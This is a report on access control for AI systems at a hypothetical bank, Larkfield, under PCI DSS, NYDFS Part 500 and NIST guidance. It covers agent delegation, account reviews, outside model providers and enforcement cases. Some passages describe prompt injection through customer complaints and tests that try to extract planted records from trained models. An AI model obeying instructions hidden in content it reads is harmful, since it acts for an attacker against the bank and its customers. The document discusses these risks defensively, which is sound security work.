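To handle a complicated complaint, the refund agent might start one subagent to search the customer's payments and another to read the shop's refund policy. The payments subagent needs a token to read that one customer's payments, while the policy subagent needs no customer data. Each should receive only part of the refund agent's access, and neither should be able to pass on more access than it received.

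Narrowing each token isn't enough when the permission is an amount of money. If an agent allowed to refund $86 gives two subagents the same limit, they could refund $172 between them without either exceeding its limit. The payment system has to count all refunds against the original case.

The bank also has to decide which identity to record. At a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, engineers noted that existing practice has often blurred the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it (Flanagan, 2026, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*). The name "Refund agent, version 4" identifies the software, which is useful when a new version starts making mistakes. But someone investigating a single refund needs to know which copy issued it and which agent or person started that copy.

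More identification can harm privacy. Flanagan points out that a service can confirm an agent's authority for an action without necessarily knowing who granted it. A delegation record may also reveal what someone was trying to achieve. If Larkfield's subagent queries a shop's system about an $86 payment, the shop may need the payment reference, but not the complaint in which the customer mentions losing a job. Larkfield can keep the full delegation chain in its own log and send outsiders a reference number for it.

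### The user's job, departures and annual reviews

Even if a bank reads "the user's job" in section 500.7 as the agent's function, it can describe that function broadly or narrowly. "Handle refunds" would justify access to every customer's payments, while "handle this complaint" would justify access to one customer's. NYDFS doesn't specify which description to use, but the narrower one fits the word "only" in the section better when the bank can practically issue a token for each case.

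Starting other agents may also change how an agent's account is classified. If the refund agent creates a new account for each subagent, its own account becomes privileged under Part 500 and subject to stricter controls. If it only requests narrower tokens from an authorisation server, it creates no accounts, and the bank has a good argument that the agent's account remains an ordinary one.

The rule on "departures" was clearly written for people, but something similar happens when a copy of an agent finishes its case, when the bank retires a version, or when the bank replaces the underlying model and keeps the account name. With short-lived tokens, a finished copy loses access automatically when its token expires. Replacing the model is more like giving a new employee a former employee's login, so Larkfield should test the new model before giving it the old one's access.

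If the head of card disputes is responsible for an agent and resigns, the bank will close that person's login, but the agent will keep running with no one responsible for it. The bank should name a successor the same day or pause the agent. It also needs to stop agents that are still working for an employee who has left. If a clerk has an agent start a long task on Friday and quits that evening, the agent should be unable to renew its token on Saturday.

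An annual review works badly for accounts that last five minutes. If Larkfield starts a new copy of the agent for each of 500 complaints a day, it will start 182,500 copies in a year. Almost all will have ended before the review, so checking only those still running would not be enough. The bank should review the rule that decides which tokens the agents can get, then compare a sample of old tokens with the cases they were for. It should also review the permanent account that the agent's software uses to request tokens, because that account still exists at the end of the year and can be used to get all the tokens.

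### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has started work on these problems but has not finished a practical guide. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project to show how firms can apply existing identity standards to agents. The questions it raises include how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, how an agent should prove that it acts for someone, how to limit the damage after a prompt injection, and whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only as long as its task.

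The paper received over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). NIST also issued a separate request for information on securing agents. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), respondents to that request broadly agreed that NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

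On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a post on design principles, followed on 27 October. By mid-November NIST had published a summary of the comments on the concept paper and was taking further comments on a rolling basis. The draft project description was still to come, according to the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which has replaced "AI" in the project's name. NIST is also preparing separate security overlays for single agents and groups of agents.

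The concept paper limits the first stage to agents inside an organisation. This would cover Larkfield's refund agent but not a customer's personal assistant that logs in to complain for them. NIST acknowledges that firms may struggle to distinguish such an agent from a human, especially if the customer has given it a password. Larkfield can at least limit each customer's login to what that customer should be able to do.

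### Are service-account rules enough?

One view is that agents need no new category because their problems are old. NIST traces most of the risks to shared credentials, long-lived keys and excessive permissions, which identity specialists have dealt with for decades. Clause 7.2.5 of PCI DSS already limits a program's account to the access it needs to operate, and the tokens in Larkfield's third design use existing standards. A separate category could even do harm if firms assumed the old rules did not apply while they waited for new ones.

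Bradshaw (2026) argues in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* that an agent also needs a named sponsor, a bounded mandate, an explicit level of autonomy and a record that investigators can use after an incident. He imagines a purchasing agent that runs on an existing service account with broad permissions, breaks spending rules and changes suppliers' bank details while "fixing" data. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) likewise treats agents as "first-class identities".

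In Bradshaw's example, a purchasing program's account lets it change bank details. That is already too much access for a service account, and applying clause 7.2.5 properly would have removed the permission. His case for a sponsor and a mandate is stronger than this example, because Requirement 7 doesn't require a record of whom a program acted for or how one agent passed its authority to another.

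A reader commenting on NIST's post objected that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. This is also true of employees and ordinary programs, but a bank can train and discipline an employee, and a reviewer can read a program's code to see how it will use its account. Neither method works well for an agent, because its next action may depend on a sentence in a customer's complaint.

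This difference matters more for how Larkfield should set permissions than for what it calls the account. For the payment system's account, the bank can reasonably ask which permissions the program will use. For the refund agent, the bank should assume that every permission may be used, in any order, and ask whether the result would be tolerable. The bank can still list the agent as a service account in its inventory, as long as the entry also names the responsible person, the cases the agent may handle and any agents it may start.

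## How are standards bodies adapting access controls to AI?

Neither Requirement 7 nor section 500.7 mentions AI agents, so a bank that lists an agent as a service account still has to decide which extra limits to set. Several standards bodies are writing more detailed guidance. Most are adapting existing security catalogues, and what they leave unchanged suggests which access rules they think already work for AI.

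### SP 800-53 and its overlays

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, with more than a thousand entries in 20 families. US federal agencies must use it, and many private firms choose to. Each control's label gives its family and number, so AC-6 is the sixth control in the access control family. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, which adds to a control, so SC-7(10) is the tenth enhancement to SC-7, the control on network boundaries.

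Organisations first judge whether a security failure in a system would do limited, serious or severe harm. They then start from the matching low, moderate or high baseline, which is a preset subset of the catalogue's controls.

Each control has a requirement, which assessors test, and a discussion, which explains the requirement without adding to it. Many controls also have parameters, which are blanks the organisation fills in, such as how often to review accounts. AC-6 requires least privilege, which limits "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)" to the access they need for their assigned tasks.

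An overlay can add controls to a baseline or remove them, set parameters, reword requirements or expand discussions. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) explain in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* that anyone may write one. The SL5 draft is an example from outside government. Organisations don't have to use the AI overlays that NIST is writing.

### NIST's overlay project

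NIST (2025) released a concept paper for its AI overlays on 14 August 2025, proposing five use cases. Larkfield's systems would fall under at least three. The fraud model is predictive AI, the support assistant is generative AI, and the refund agent is a single agent. The multi-agent use case would apply once the refund agent starts subagents. The fifth use case is for AI developers.

Pillitteri and Vassilev describe a four-step method in which NIST picks a use case, identifies the risks that AI adds, selects and tailors controls for those risks, and looks for gaps in the controls an organisation already has. Their example controls for model poisoning include least privilege, integrity checks and input validation. Larkfield may already have all three for its payment systems but not have extended them to the servers that train its models.

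The project is running late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, but in January 2026 it instead released an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay and a plan for five reports. IR 8605 would explain the method, and volumes A to D would cover predictive AI, generative AI, developers and agents. NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two reports by the end of June and finish the series in 2027.

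In May, Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that Pillitteri, who manages the NIST group responsible, expected the predictive draft that summer and the agent draft by early autumn. The agent overlay will draw on more than 500 responses to a request for information about agent security, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026).

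On 20 October NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, after an executive order required federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". At the start of December, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (NIST, 2026), still had the January outline but no draft overlays. The outline is therefore the best available evidence of NIST's approach, although NIST describes the outline's list of controls as incomplete.

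### Least privilege with the same requirement

The outline covers 11 example controls. NIST expands the discussion of all 11 but changes none of their requirements, although the format would allow it to. It suggests a parameter for one control, vulnerability scanning, which firms would repeat after significant changes to a model or pipeline. NIST also asked reviewers whether AI needs controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

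The new discussion for AC-6 applies least privilege to "users, services, models, and pipelines", and covers AI agents and access to data throughout a model's life. NIST suggests that each inference service, training pipeline and agent that monitors models have its own identity. Service accounts should have access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. NIST also expects people and programs to need different access at different stages of a model's life. At Larkfield, for example, the training job needs the clean transcripts while it runs and could lose access to them between runs.

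NIST could leave the AC-6 requirement unchanged because it already covers programs and refers to tasks. For AI, AC-6 lacked a list of what needs permissions and what needs protection. Section 500.7 would be harder to extend to AI because it limits access by "the user's job".

The new advice is in AC-6's discussion, so it isn't a requirement. Larkfield would not fail AC-6 merely for ignoring it and letting its training job and inference service share an account. It could still fail because the shared account would let the inference service read training data it doesn't need.

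NIST assumes that an organisation has already put the moderate baseline in place, so the overlay's outline leaves out account management (AC-2) and separation of duties (AC-5). A bank that adopted only the overlay would have detailed advice on pipeline identities but no requirement to review its accounts.

### Leaks through permitted answers

Six of the 11 example controls are not in the moderate baseline. The most important of these for access is SC-7(10), which requires an organisation to prevent the unauthorised removal of information (exfiltration) and to test for it at intervals the organisation sets.

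In an ordinary system, SC-7(10) might stop an intruder from sending a customer database to an outside server. In the outline, NIST extends the control to model algorithms and training data that leak "as a function of application usage", which would include leaks through the model's answers. Neither Requirement 7 nor section 500.7 directly addresses such leaks.

NIST labels each control with codes for the attacks it addresses. The codes for AC-6 (least privilege) refer to poisoning, while those for SC-7(10) include model extraction and the reconstruction of training data. NIST therefore doesn't rely on least privilege alone to stop a model from leaking what it has learned. The codes may change because NIST (2026) published a new draft of its attack taxonomy in November, this time focused on agents.

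The SL5 draft uses the same control for its hardware limit on outgoing data. Short answers would still get through that limit, so a developer worried about stolen weights and answers that reveal sensitive information would need both measures.

Larkfield could test its support assistant by adding 50 invented customers to the training transcripts, each with a false account number. After every round of fine-tuning, a tester would sign in as a clerk and try to extract the numbers, first by entering only a customer's name and then by entering the full sentence that preceded the number. The second attempt matters because attackers extract more when they already know more, according to the NIST taxonomy. Even if the tester recovers nothing, real numbers could still leak, particularly those that appear more often than the planted ones.

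The outline applies SC-7(10) only after deployment, on the grounds that ordinary IT security may be enough to prevent exfiltration during development. This is optimistic, because the intruder at Fireworks AI reached datasets and incomplete weights before any finished model was in use. Ordinary controls might have prevented that, but a firm can't know without testing them.

### NIST's other guidance

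SP 800-218A, the guidance on secure AI development by Booth and colleagues, is stricter about weights. It recommends that developers allow only indirect access to them and consider preventing all human access. It also recommends storing weights separately from training data, and reward models, which score a model's answers during training, separately from both. It applies least privilege to training pipelines and model registries too.

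Unlike the overlay outline, SP 800-218A contains new tasks. The software framework it extends had no tasks for protecting training data or model weights, so Booth and colleagues added one for each and gave both high priority. But the guidance stops before deployment, so a bank can't rely on it for a live endpoint or agent.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) takes a third approach. It adds priorities and advice for AI to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of outcomes such as "only authorised users have access". In May 2026, NIST showed sample wording on agents. Each agent would have a unique, traceable identity and least-privilege access to data, models, tools and APIs. Organisations would keep passwords and keys in approved vaults, and out of code, settings files and prompts. The advice on prompts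 is specific to AI, since a key in a prompt may end up in a log or an answer.

The sample wording also suggests agents that detect misuse of credentials and then cancel tokens or lock accounts. If Larkfield used such an agent and it could lock other people's accounts, the agent's own account would almost certainly be privileged under Part 500. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's page under its new name, lists the work as still in comment review.

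### Standards from outside NIST

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2025) is guidance mainly for developers of the largest models. It lists high-priority steps that every user of the profile should treat as a minimum, including red-teaming (simulated attacks) and limits on acceptable risk. Its resources on protecting model weights come under Measure 2.7, which is not one of those steps. A developer could therefore meet this minimum without following the advice on weights, so Larkfield should ask a model supplier about weight security separately.

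The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. The matrix builds on the group's older catalogue for cloud services and contains 243 control objectives in 18 domains, one of them on model security. It divides responsibility among cloud providers, model providers, application providers and customers. This is useful to a bank that rents a model, because the bank remains responsible for its own compliance under PCI DSS and Part 500 even when another company runs the system.

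EN 304 223, a standard from the European body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI across a system's life. ETSI based it on a voluntary British code of practice. The requirements for developers include protecting APIs against attacks on the model, for instance with rate limits, and giving an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function.

ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, focus more on management. A company can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 for how it governs AI, but the standard has no specific control for access to model weights, so a supplier's certificate is weak evidence that its weights are secure. The general access rules in ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 apply to AI systems as they do to other software.

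| Guidance | Weights | Training data | Endpoints | Agents | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST overlay outline | Accounts reach only specific model files | Accounts reach only specific datasets | Separate identity for each inference service; exfiltration tests | Least privilege applies | No; unfinished |
| SP 800-218A | Indirect access only | Protect from unauthorised access and changes | Live systems out of scope | Live systems out of scope | No |
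| Cyber AI Profile, May 2026 wording | Least-privilege access for agents | Least-privilege access for agents | Least-privilege access to APIs for agents | Unique identities; keys in vaults | No; unfinished |
| Barrett and colleagues | Resources outside the minimum steps | Audits | Structured access or staged release | Left mainly to future versions | No |
| AI Controls Matrix | Model security domain | Data security and privacy domain | Interface security domain | Identity and access domain | No |
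| EN 304 223 | Access controls for models | Non-public data only in training and development environments | Protection against attacks through APIs | Only the permissions needed to function | Only if a law or contract requires it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No specific control | Data management and provenance | No specific control | No specific control | No; companies can seek certification |

Voluntary guidance can still affect a bank. *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that the Cyber AI Profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. That is plausible in New York, where NYDFS already considers recognised frameworks when it sets penalties, though the Profile should carry less weight while it is still a draft.

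### Comparison with Requirement 7 and section 500.7

The next table compares the two rules with the AI outline and the moderate baseline it assumes. "Proposed" marks controls that NIST has listed for the overlay but has not yet written advice on.

| Subject | SP 800-53 | PCI DSS | Section 500.7 | Which asks for more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege for people | AC-6 | 7.2.1, 7.2.2 | (a)(1) | Roughly equal |
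| Least privilege for programs | AC-6, with AI examples | 7.2.5 | Clear only for privileged accounts | NIST in detail; PCI DSS in force |
| Separate identities for pipelines and inference services | AC-6 discussion | Not in Requirement 7 | None | NIST, as a suggestion |
| Access reviews | AC-6(7); the firm sets the interval | Every six months for people | Annually | PCI DSS |
| Default when no rule grants access | AC-3 (proposed) enforces permissions but sets no default | "Deny all" (7.3.3) | None | PCI DSS |
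| Direct queries of stored data | No specific rule | Administrators only (7.2.6) | None | PCI DSS |
| Access after someone leaves | PS-4; the firm sets the deadline | Immediate removal (8.2.5) | Prompt removal | PCI DSS |
| Leaks through answers | SC-7(10); SI-15, output filtering (proposed) | Not in Requirement 7 | None | NIST |
| Tags stating permitted uses of personal data | PT-3(1) (proposed) | None | None | NIST |

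PCI DSS is stricter than NIST where a rule needs a number or a default. NIST writes for every kind of organisation, so it leaves many of these choices open, and a bank that made them carelessly could satisfy SP 800-53 but fail its PCI DSS assessment. NIST asks for more than PCI DSS where information can leak without anyone exceeding their permissions.

Larkfield can combine them fairly easily by keeping the six-monthly reviews and "deny all" default from PCI DSS, using the AC-6 discussion as a checklist of accounts, and testing each model trained on customer data for leaks.

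### Old catalogues and new failures

The main argument for adapting existing control catalogues is that many firms already know SP 800-53 and assessors can test its controls using published procedures, whereas much AI guidance is too general to assess consistently. Pillitteri and Vassilev expect the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for other software, and NIST (2025) says firms don't have to start from scratch.

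SP 800-53 also had controls that suit AI before the current wave of language models. Two of them, output filtering and differential privacy, are on NIST's proposed list for the overlay. The list has nearly 50 controls, and the relevance of some, such as automatic voltage controls for power equipment, is less obvious.

One argument against this approach is that security catalogues usually treat instructions and data as separate. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that AI blurs this boundary and that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly. AC-6 can limit the damage if the refund agent follows instructions in a malicious complaint, but it can't stop the agent from following them.

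The outline's advice on SI-3(8), the detection of unauthorised commands, would work badly for models that read free text. NIST suggests checking a model's input for system commands in much the same way that firms detect SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in a form. Software can look for database commands because they have a fixed grammar. The same method could work for the fraud model, which takes amounts and merchant codes, but a malicious instruction in a complaint may be an ordinary polite sentence. Even predictive AI can have this problem, since one of NIST's two example systems screens job applicants' CVs, and applicants can write whatever they like.

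These objections are strong when applied to a model's behaviour, but weak for its files and accounts. A weights file needs an owner, a short list of readers and a log, like any other sensitive file. A new catalogue wouldn't solve the harder problem of the model's behaviour either, because no control yet reliably stops a language model from following a hidden instruction. Until one does, the new catalogue would still need a control that limits what the account of Larkfield's refund agent can do.

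## What would an assessor or examiner ask to see?

Larkfield has to prove that it limits every account with access to its AI systems, or it could fail an assessment even if those limits are in place. PCI DSS assessors test a bank's controls using a published procedure for each clause. NYDFS relies mainly on the bank's annual certification, but its examiners can ask for the records that support it. For both, the useful evidence is account lists, system settings and dated approvals.

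### How each rule is tested

Under the defined approach, a PCI DSS assessor follows the test printed beside the requirement. Clause 7.3.1 requires an access control system that covers all system components, and the assessor checks this by examining vendor documentation and system settings, according to WithPCI's *7.3.1 An access control system(s) is in place that restricts access*. For the support assistant, that could mean the settings of the call archive, the training servers, the endpoint and the log store. A written policy of restricting access would not be enough to pass this test.

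Under the customized approach, the assessor devises tests for the bank's own control and judges it against the clause's objective, which for 7.3.1 is that firms manage access rights "via mechanisms intended for that purpose". Software that checks a clerk's login before fetching a document qualifies, but a language model trained to decline certain questions probably doesn't, since its main purpose is to answer questions.

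The customized approach may be more useful for short-lived agents. Larkfield could use it to justify reviewing the token rule and a sample of old tokens instead of each agent's expired identity. Larkfield would have to document the control, test it and analyse its risks before the assessor arrived.

Assessors may use AI for work such as reviewing documents and drafting reports. In its guidance, the PCI Security Standards Council calls AI "a tool, not an assessor" and holds human assessors responsible for every finding. Assessors should also tell clients they use AI and get their consent. Larkfield should ask where its account lists would go, because the lists would show an intruder which accounts are worth stealing.

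Instead of a clause-by-clause test, NYDFS requires the bank to certify its compliance each April and keep the supporting records for five years. As a Class A company, Larkfield also needs independent audits of its cybersecurity programme. Examiners sometimes find incidents that a firm has not reported. NYDFS learned of six email break-ins at Rocket Mortgage only during an on-site examination in October 2021, as LaMantia (2026) reports in *Rocket Mortgage agrees to pay New York $6.75M in cybersecurity penalties*.

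A weak control can also make the certification a violation. Frankfurt Kurnit describes a consent order (a formal settlement) in which NYDFS cited both the certification rule and the lack of multi-factor authentication on a mailbox.

### Risk analyses and compensating controls

PCI DSS lets a firm set its own schedule only where a clause allows it, as clause 7.2.5.1 does for reviews of service accounts. In its targeted risk analysis, the firm must identify what it is protecting, the threats, and the factors that make harm more likely or more serious, and then justify the interval it chose. It must review the analysis at least once a year.

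Larkfield's analysis for the refund agent could start from how long an unnecessary permission would stay in place. If a permission becomes unnecessary at a random time, it remains for half the interval between reviews on average. With monthly reviews, that is about 15 days, in which the agent handles 7,500 complaints at 500 a day. With annual reviews, it is six months and about 91,000 complaints. An annual review would be hard to justify for this agent, though the bank could justify one for a program that only counts calls.

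A risk analysis can't extend the six-month limit for reviewing people's access, however harmless that access is, and it can't replace the "deny all" default.

A firm can use a compensating control when a documented technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting a PCI DSS requirement as written. The control must meet the requirement's intent, provide similar protection and go beyond what PCI DSS already requires. Suppose Larkfield's old notebook software can't give people access to one dataset without giving them access to all of them. The bank could run an isolated copy of the software for each project, containing only that project's data. Logging everyone's activity would not be enough, because PCI DSS requires logs anyway.

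A compensating control also can't make up for something the bank failed to do in the past. If nobody reviewed the assistant's accounts in March, extra monitoring in September doesn't replace the missed review. The bank has to follow its process for late reviews instead.

Part 500 allows substitute controls only for specific requirements. The chief information security officer can approve them for multi-factor authentication, encrypting stored NPI and blocking common passwords. Section 500.7 has no general exception for AI systems that are hard to restrict, although the bank's risk assessment affects how the bank applies the section.

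### A review of the support assistant's accounts

Suppose Larkfield reviews the assistant on 1 September. Larkfield exports a list of every account that can use the assistant, change it, or read its data and logs, and compares the list with personnel records. To avoid arguing about which systems are in scope, it applies the PCI DSS rules to all of them.

| Accounts | Number | Permission | Last use | Owner | Removed | Left |
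|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 509 | Ask questions | 500 in the past week; 9 before June | Head of call centre | 9 | 500 |
| Labellers | 12 | Read and label clean transcripts | 4 in August; 8 in March | Data steward | 8 | 4 |
| Data scientists | 9 | Read a sample of clean transcripts | 6 in August; 3 in February | Head of data science | 3 | 6 |
| Quality reviewers | 5 | Read masked logs | August | Head of call centre | 0 | 5 |
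| Data steward and release manager | 2 | Approve data; promote models | August | Chief technology officer | 0 | 2 |
| Registry administrators | 3 | Manage permissions | 2 in August; 1 never | Chief technology officer | 1 | 2 |
| Vendor's engineers | 3 | Maintain servers | January | Head of infrastructure | 3 | 0 |
| Pipeline and assistant services | 5 | Run their own steps | August | Head of data science | 0 | 5 |
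| Old ingestion job | 1 | Read the whole call archive | July last year | None | 1 | 0 |
| Reporting program | 1 | Read full conversations | August | Head of call centre | 0 | 1 |
| Refund agent | 1 | Ask for draft replies | August | Head of card disputes | 0 | 1 |
| Trial complaints agent | 1 | Read clean transcripts; ask questions | April | Left the bank in June | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **552** | | | | **26** | **526** |

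The 509 clerks' accounts take less work to review than a reader might expect from the table, because they all get the same permission from one role. The reviewer checks that permission once, then checks that each person is still a clerk. Seven have moved to other departments and two have left the bank.

The two leavers are a more serious finding than the seven transfers. Clause 8.2.5 required the bank to revoke the leavers' access immediately, so the bank needs to find out why it didn't and whether anyone used the accounts after they left. The vendor's accounts suggest that another control also failed, because they had been idle since January and clause 8.2.6 gives the bank 90 days to remove or disable inactive user accounts.

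The old ingestion job may be the most dangerous entry. It predates the bank's cleaning step and could still read every transcript, including the full card numbers. Although nobody had used the job for over a year, anyone who found its key could have used it to read those transcripts.

Checking last-use dates finds only the permissions that nobody uses. The reporting program reads whole conversations every month but needs only the number of calls, so a reviewer who checked only dates would have approved its access. Larkfield keeps the program's account but limits it to the log that records who called the model and when. An unused account may still be needed, such as a spare administrator's account for emergencies, but in this case the owner could not explain why the bank needed a third.

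For each decision, the bank records the old permission, the new one, the reason, the approver and the date. The entry for the reporting program might show that the head of the call centre approved the narrower access on 3 September because the report contains no conversation text. The registry administrators should not review their own accounts, and no agent should approve any of them. Management then acknowledges that the remaining access is appropriate, as clauses 7.2.4 and 7.2.5.1 require.

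The assessor will want the account list from before the review, the review decisions, and a new account list from afterwards. Without the second list, the bank can show that someone approved 26 removals but not that anyone carried them out.

### Combining the review dates

Larkfield can fit both rules into one calendar by using the shortest interval that applies to each account. It reviews people's access on 1 March and 1 September, which satisfies both rules. Based on its risk analysis, it reviews access monthly for the refund agent, quarterly for the pipeline jobs and annually for the reporting program. Because section 500.7 is unclear about service accounts, the bank reviews them all at least once a year.

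The bank also needs to review an agent's account as soon as its owner leaves or the bank replaces the agent's model, even if no scheduled review is due.

### Data already in the weights

All 526 remaining accounts could have the right access while the model still holds information its users shouldn't see. Suppose the bank later discovers that the cleaning job missed card numbers in 40 of the 400,000 transcripts. No account has too much access to the training data, and the 500 clerks have none, but they can all query a model trained on those transcripts. Similarly, deleting the old ingestion job's account doesn't remove any transcripts it copied into an earlier training set.

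An account review can't find this because it compares people with their permissions, and no permission covers a number the model has memorised. Larkfield should therefore add an entry for each model version that someone can still run. The entry would list the version of the data used to train the model, the groups allowed to use the model, and the date and result of the last attempt to extract planted records. If a group may use the model but may not read its training data, the reviewer has to decide whether cleaning and testing justify the difference. Neither Requirement 7 nor section 500.7 prescribes such an entry, but it would help the bank explain its decision to an examiner.

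### Checking an outside model provider

If Larkfield rents a model from another company, it remains responsible for its own compliance but can review only its own accounts, not the provider's.

Under PCI DSS, a provider that handles card data for the bank is a third-party service provider. Under Requirement 12.8, the bank must keep a list of these providers, investigate them before hiring, and have them acknowledge in writing that they are responsible for the card data they handle. The bank must also record which requirements each side meets and check the provider's compliance at least once a year. Under 12.9, the provider must supply this information on request.

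Providers often answer with an attestation of compliance, a signed summary of an assessment. Larkfield has to check which services it covers. An AI company might have one that covers the system that takes its customers' card payments but not who can read prompts sent to its models. If the bank removes all card numbers before sending a prompt, it may not need the provider to comply with PCI DSS for this service, but Part 500 would still apply to customers' names and account numbers.

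NYDFS's *Guidance on Managing Risks Related to Third-Party Service Providers* (2025) explains what the bank's policy on outside providers under section 500.11 might cover and adds no new obligations. It suggests asking how a provider controls access to its own systems and whether its staff use unique, traceable accounts. Contracts should require access controls that comply with section 500.7. NYDFS also recommends that firms consider a clause on whether the provider may use their data to train AI models.

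Much of the evidence comes from the provider itself.

| Question | What Larkfield can check | What it needs from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Who can send requests on the bank's behalf? | Its own accounts and keys | Records of every key issued for the bank |
| Where do the prompts go? | What leaves its own network | A list of subcontractors |
| Who can read stored prompts? | Very little | An independent audit report; logs of staff access |
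| Has the provider trained a model on them? | Whether planted records appear in answers | A contractual promise |
| Has access ended after the contract? | Cancelled keys and tokens | A certificate of deletion |

To test whether its prompts are used for training, Larkfield could include an invented customer with a distinctive account number in some of them, then ask the provider's next model for the number. A correct answer would be strong evidence that the provider had trained on the prompts. Not getting one would prove little, because models don't repeat everything they learn.

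The right to audit a provider would help, but many banks don't have it. Pape (2026), in *New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech*, cites a survey in which only 58% of community and midsize banks had the right to audit their IT provider. The figure covers IT providers in general and doesn't measure how many banks lack access controls for AI. A small bank may have even less influence over a large AI company.

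NYDFS acknowledges that firms can't always negotiate the terms they want with providers. In those cases, it suggests sending the provider less data, replacing sensitive values with tokens, and relying on independent assessments where possible. For Larkfield, sending less data is the best of these, because it works even if the provider's access controls fail.

When the contract ends, NYDFS expects the bank to disable the provider's access, including service accounts, OAuth tokens and API connections. It also advises confirming that the provider has deleted backups, snapshots and cached datasets. The list doesn't include models trained on the bank's data, so a provider could delete everything on it and still keep a model that had memorised customers' details. The contract should therefore either ban such training or specify what happens to the resulting model.

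Using one provider for several systems adds another risk. Pape (2026) reports in *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure* that NYDFS has asked firms to identify where several critical functions depend on the same company. If Larkfield ran the support assistant and the refund agent on one company's models, a single break-in at that company could expose both. Separate keys would limit what a thief could do with one stolen key, but would not help if an intruder controlled the provider's own systems.

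In April 2026, two Delta Dental companies agreed to a $2.25 million settlement over a flaw in MOVEit, a supplier's file-transfer program. Pillsbury says recent cases confirm that firms remain directly accountable when they rely on vendors.

### Penalties under section 500.7

The clearest case on access privileges involved a title insurer whose website had a flaw that let the public see other people's information, including social security numbers and banking details. The company had found the flaw as early as 2018 but did not fix it. It paid $1 million in November 2023 for violating rules that included section 500.7, as Orrick's *NYDFS settles with title insurance company for $1 million* (2023) reports. NYDFS had originally alleged many more violations, but Alston & Bird's *NYDFS Releases Consent Order in First Enforcement Action* notes that the final order kept only two, both about access.

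This case weakens the argument that section 500.7 concerns only people who work for the firm, because members of the public could see the records. A bank whose chatbot showed one customer another's balance could face the same charge, however "user" is defined. But a consent order is a settlement, so no court tested NYDFS's interpretation. Firms also did not have to comply with the section's current access rules until May 2025.

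OneMain Financial, a consumer lender, paid a $4.25 million fine to NYDFS in May 2023. Workplace Privacy Report's *NYSDFS Fines Lender and Mortgage Servicer $4.25M for Cybersecurity Failures* (2023) lists section 500.7 among the provisions NYDFS cited. According to JD Supra, the department said OneMain had failed to manage access privileges and the risks from outside providers, and had no formal method for developing secure software.

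In another case, attackers got into an insurer's quotation portal for independent agents and generated reports containing the full driver's licence numbers of about 4,000 New Yorkers. LexBlog reports that the agents may have been sharing credentials. NYDFS cited section 500.7 because the insurer had not limited access through strong controls such as multi-factor authentication. Larkfield would face a similar problem if several data scientists shared the training job's password.

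NYDFS doesn't always cite section 500.7 when attackers gain unauthorized access. In 2023, attackers called the help desk of the mortgage company Mr. Cooper, pretended to be employees and got temporary passwords. The breach exposed the data of 14.7 million current and former customers. Mr. Cooper agreed in November 2026 to pay $4.75 million, and Rocket, which now owns it, agreed to pay $2 million for separate failures. Data Governance Signal's *NYDFS settles with Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper for $6.75m* lists violations of the rules on multi-factor authentication, data disposal, incident reporting and risk assessment, but not section 500.7.

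None of the published accounts of these cases mentions an AI system. The most relevant precedent for AI may be a smaller penalty, which Orrick's *NYDFS settles with money transmitter for $250K over alleged cybersecurity regulation violations* (2026) describes. In August 2026, a money transmitter agreed to pay $250,000 after NYDFS found that its risk assessment was too weak to guide its cybersecurity programme. NYDFS expects firms to include AI in their risk assessments. If Larkfield left out the refund agent, it could violate the regulation even if the agent's permissions were correct.

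### The May 2026 letters

NYDFS issued two letters on 21 May 2026. One warns that frontier AI models could help attackers find and exploit software flaws much faster. The other recommends measures for any period of heightened threat, whether caused by AI or by events such as an international conflict. The letters are mostly about defending a bank from other people's AI, so they don't settle how section 500.7 applies to the bank's own models.

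Their main advice on access is to "conduct privileged access reviews, especially for threat-relevant users, systems, and devices", as quoted by Data Protection Report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* lists related measures that firms should consider: dividing their networks so that an intruder can't move freely, using phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, and checking people's identities carefully before enrolling them in it. The identity check is especially relevant after the help-desk calls at Mr. Cooper.

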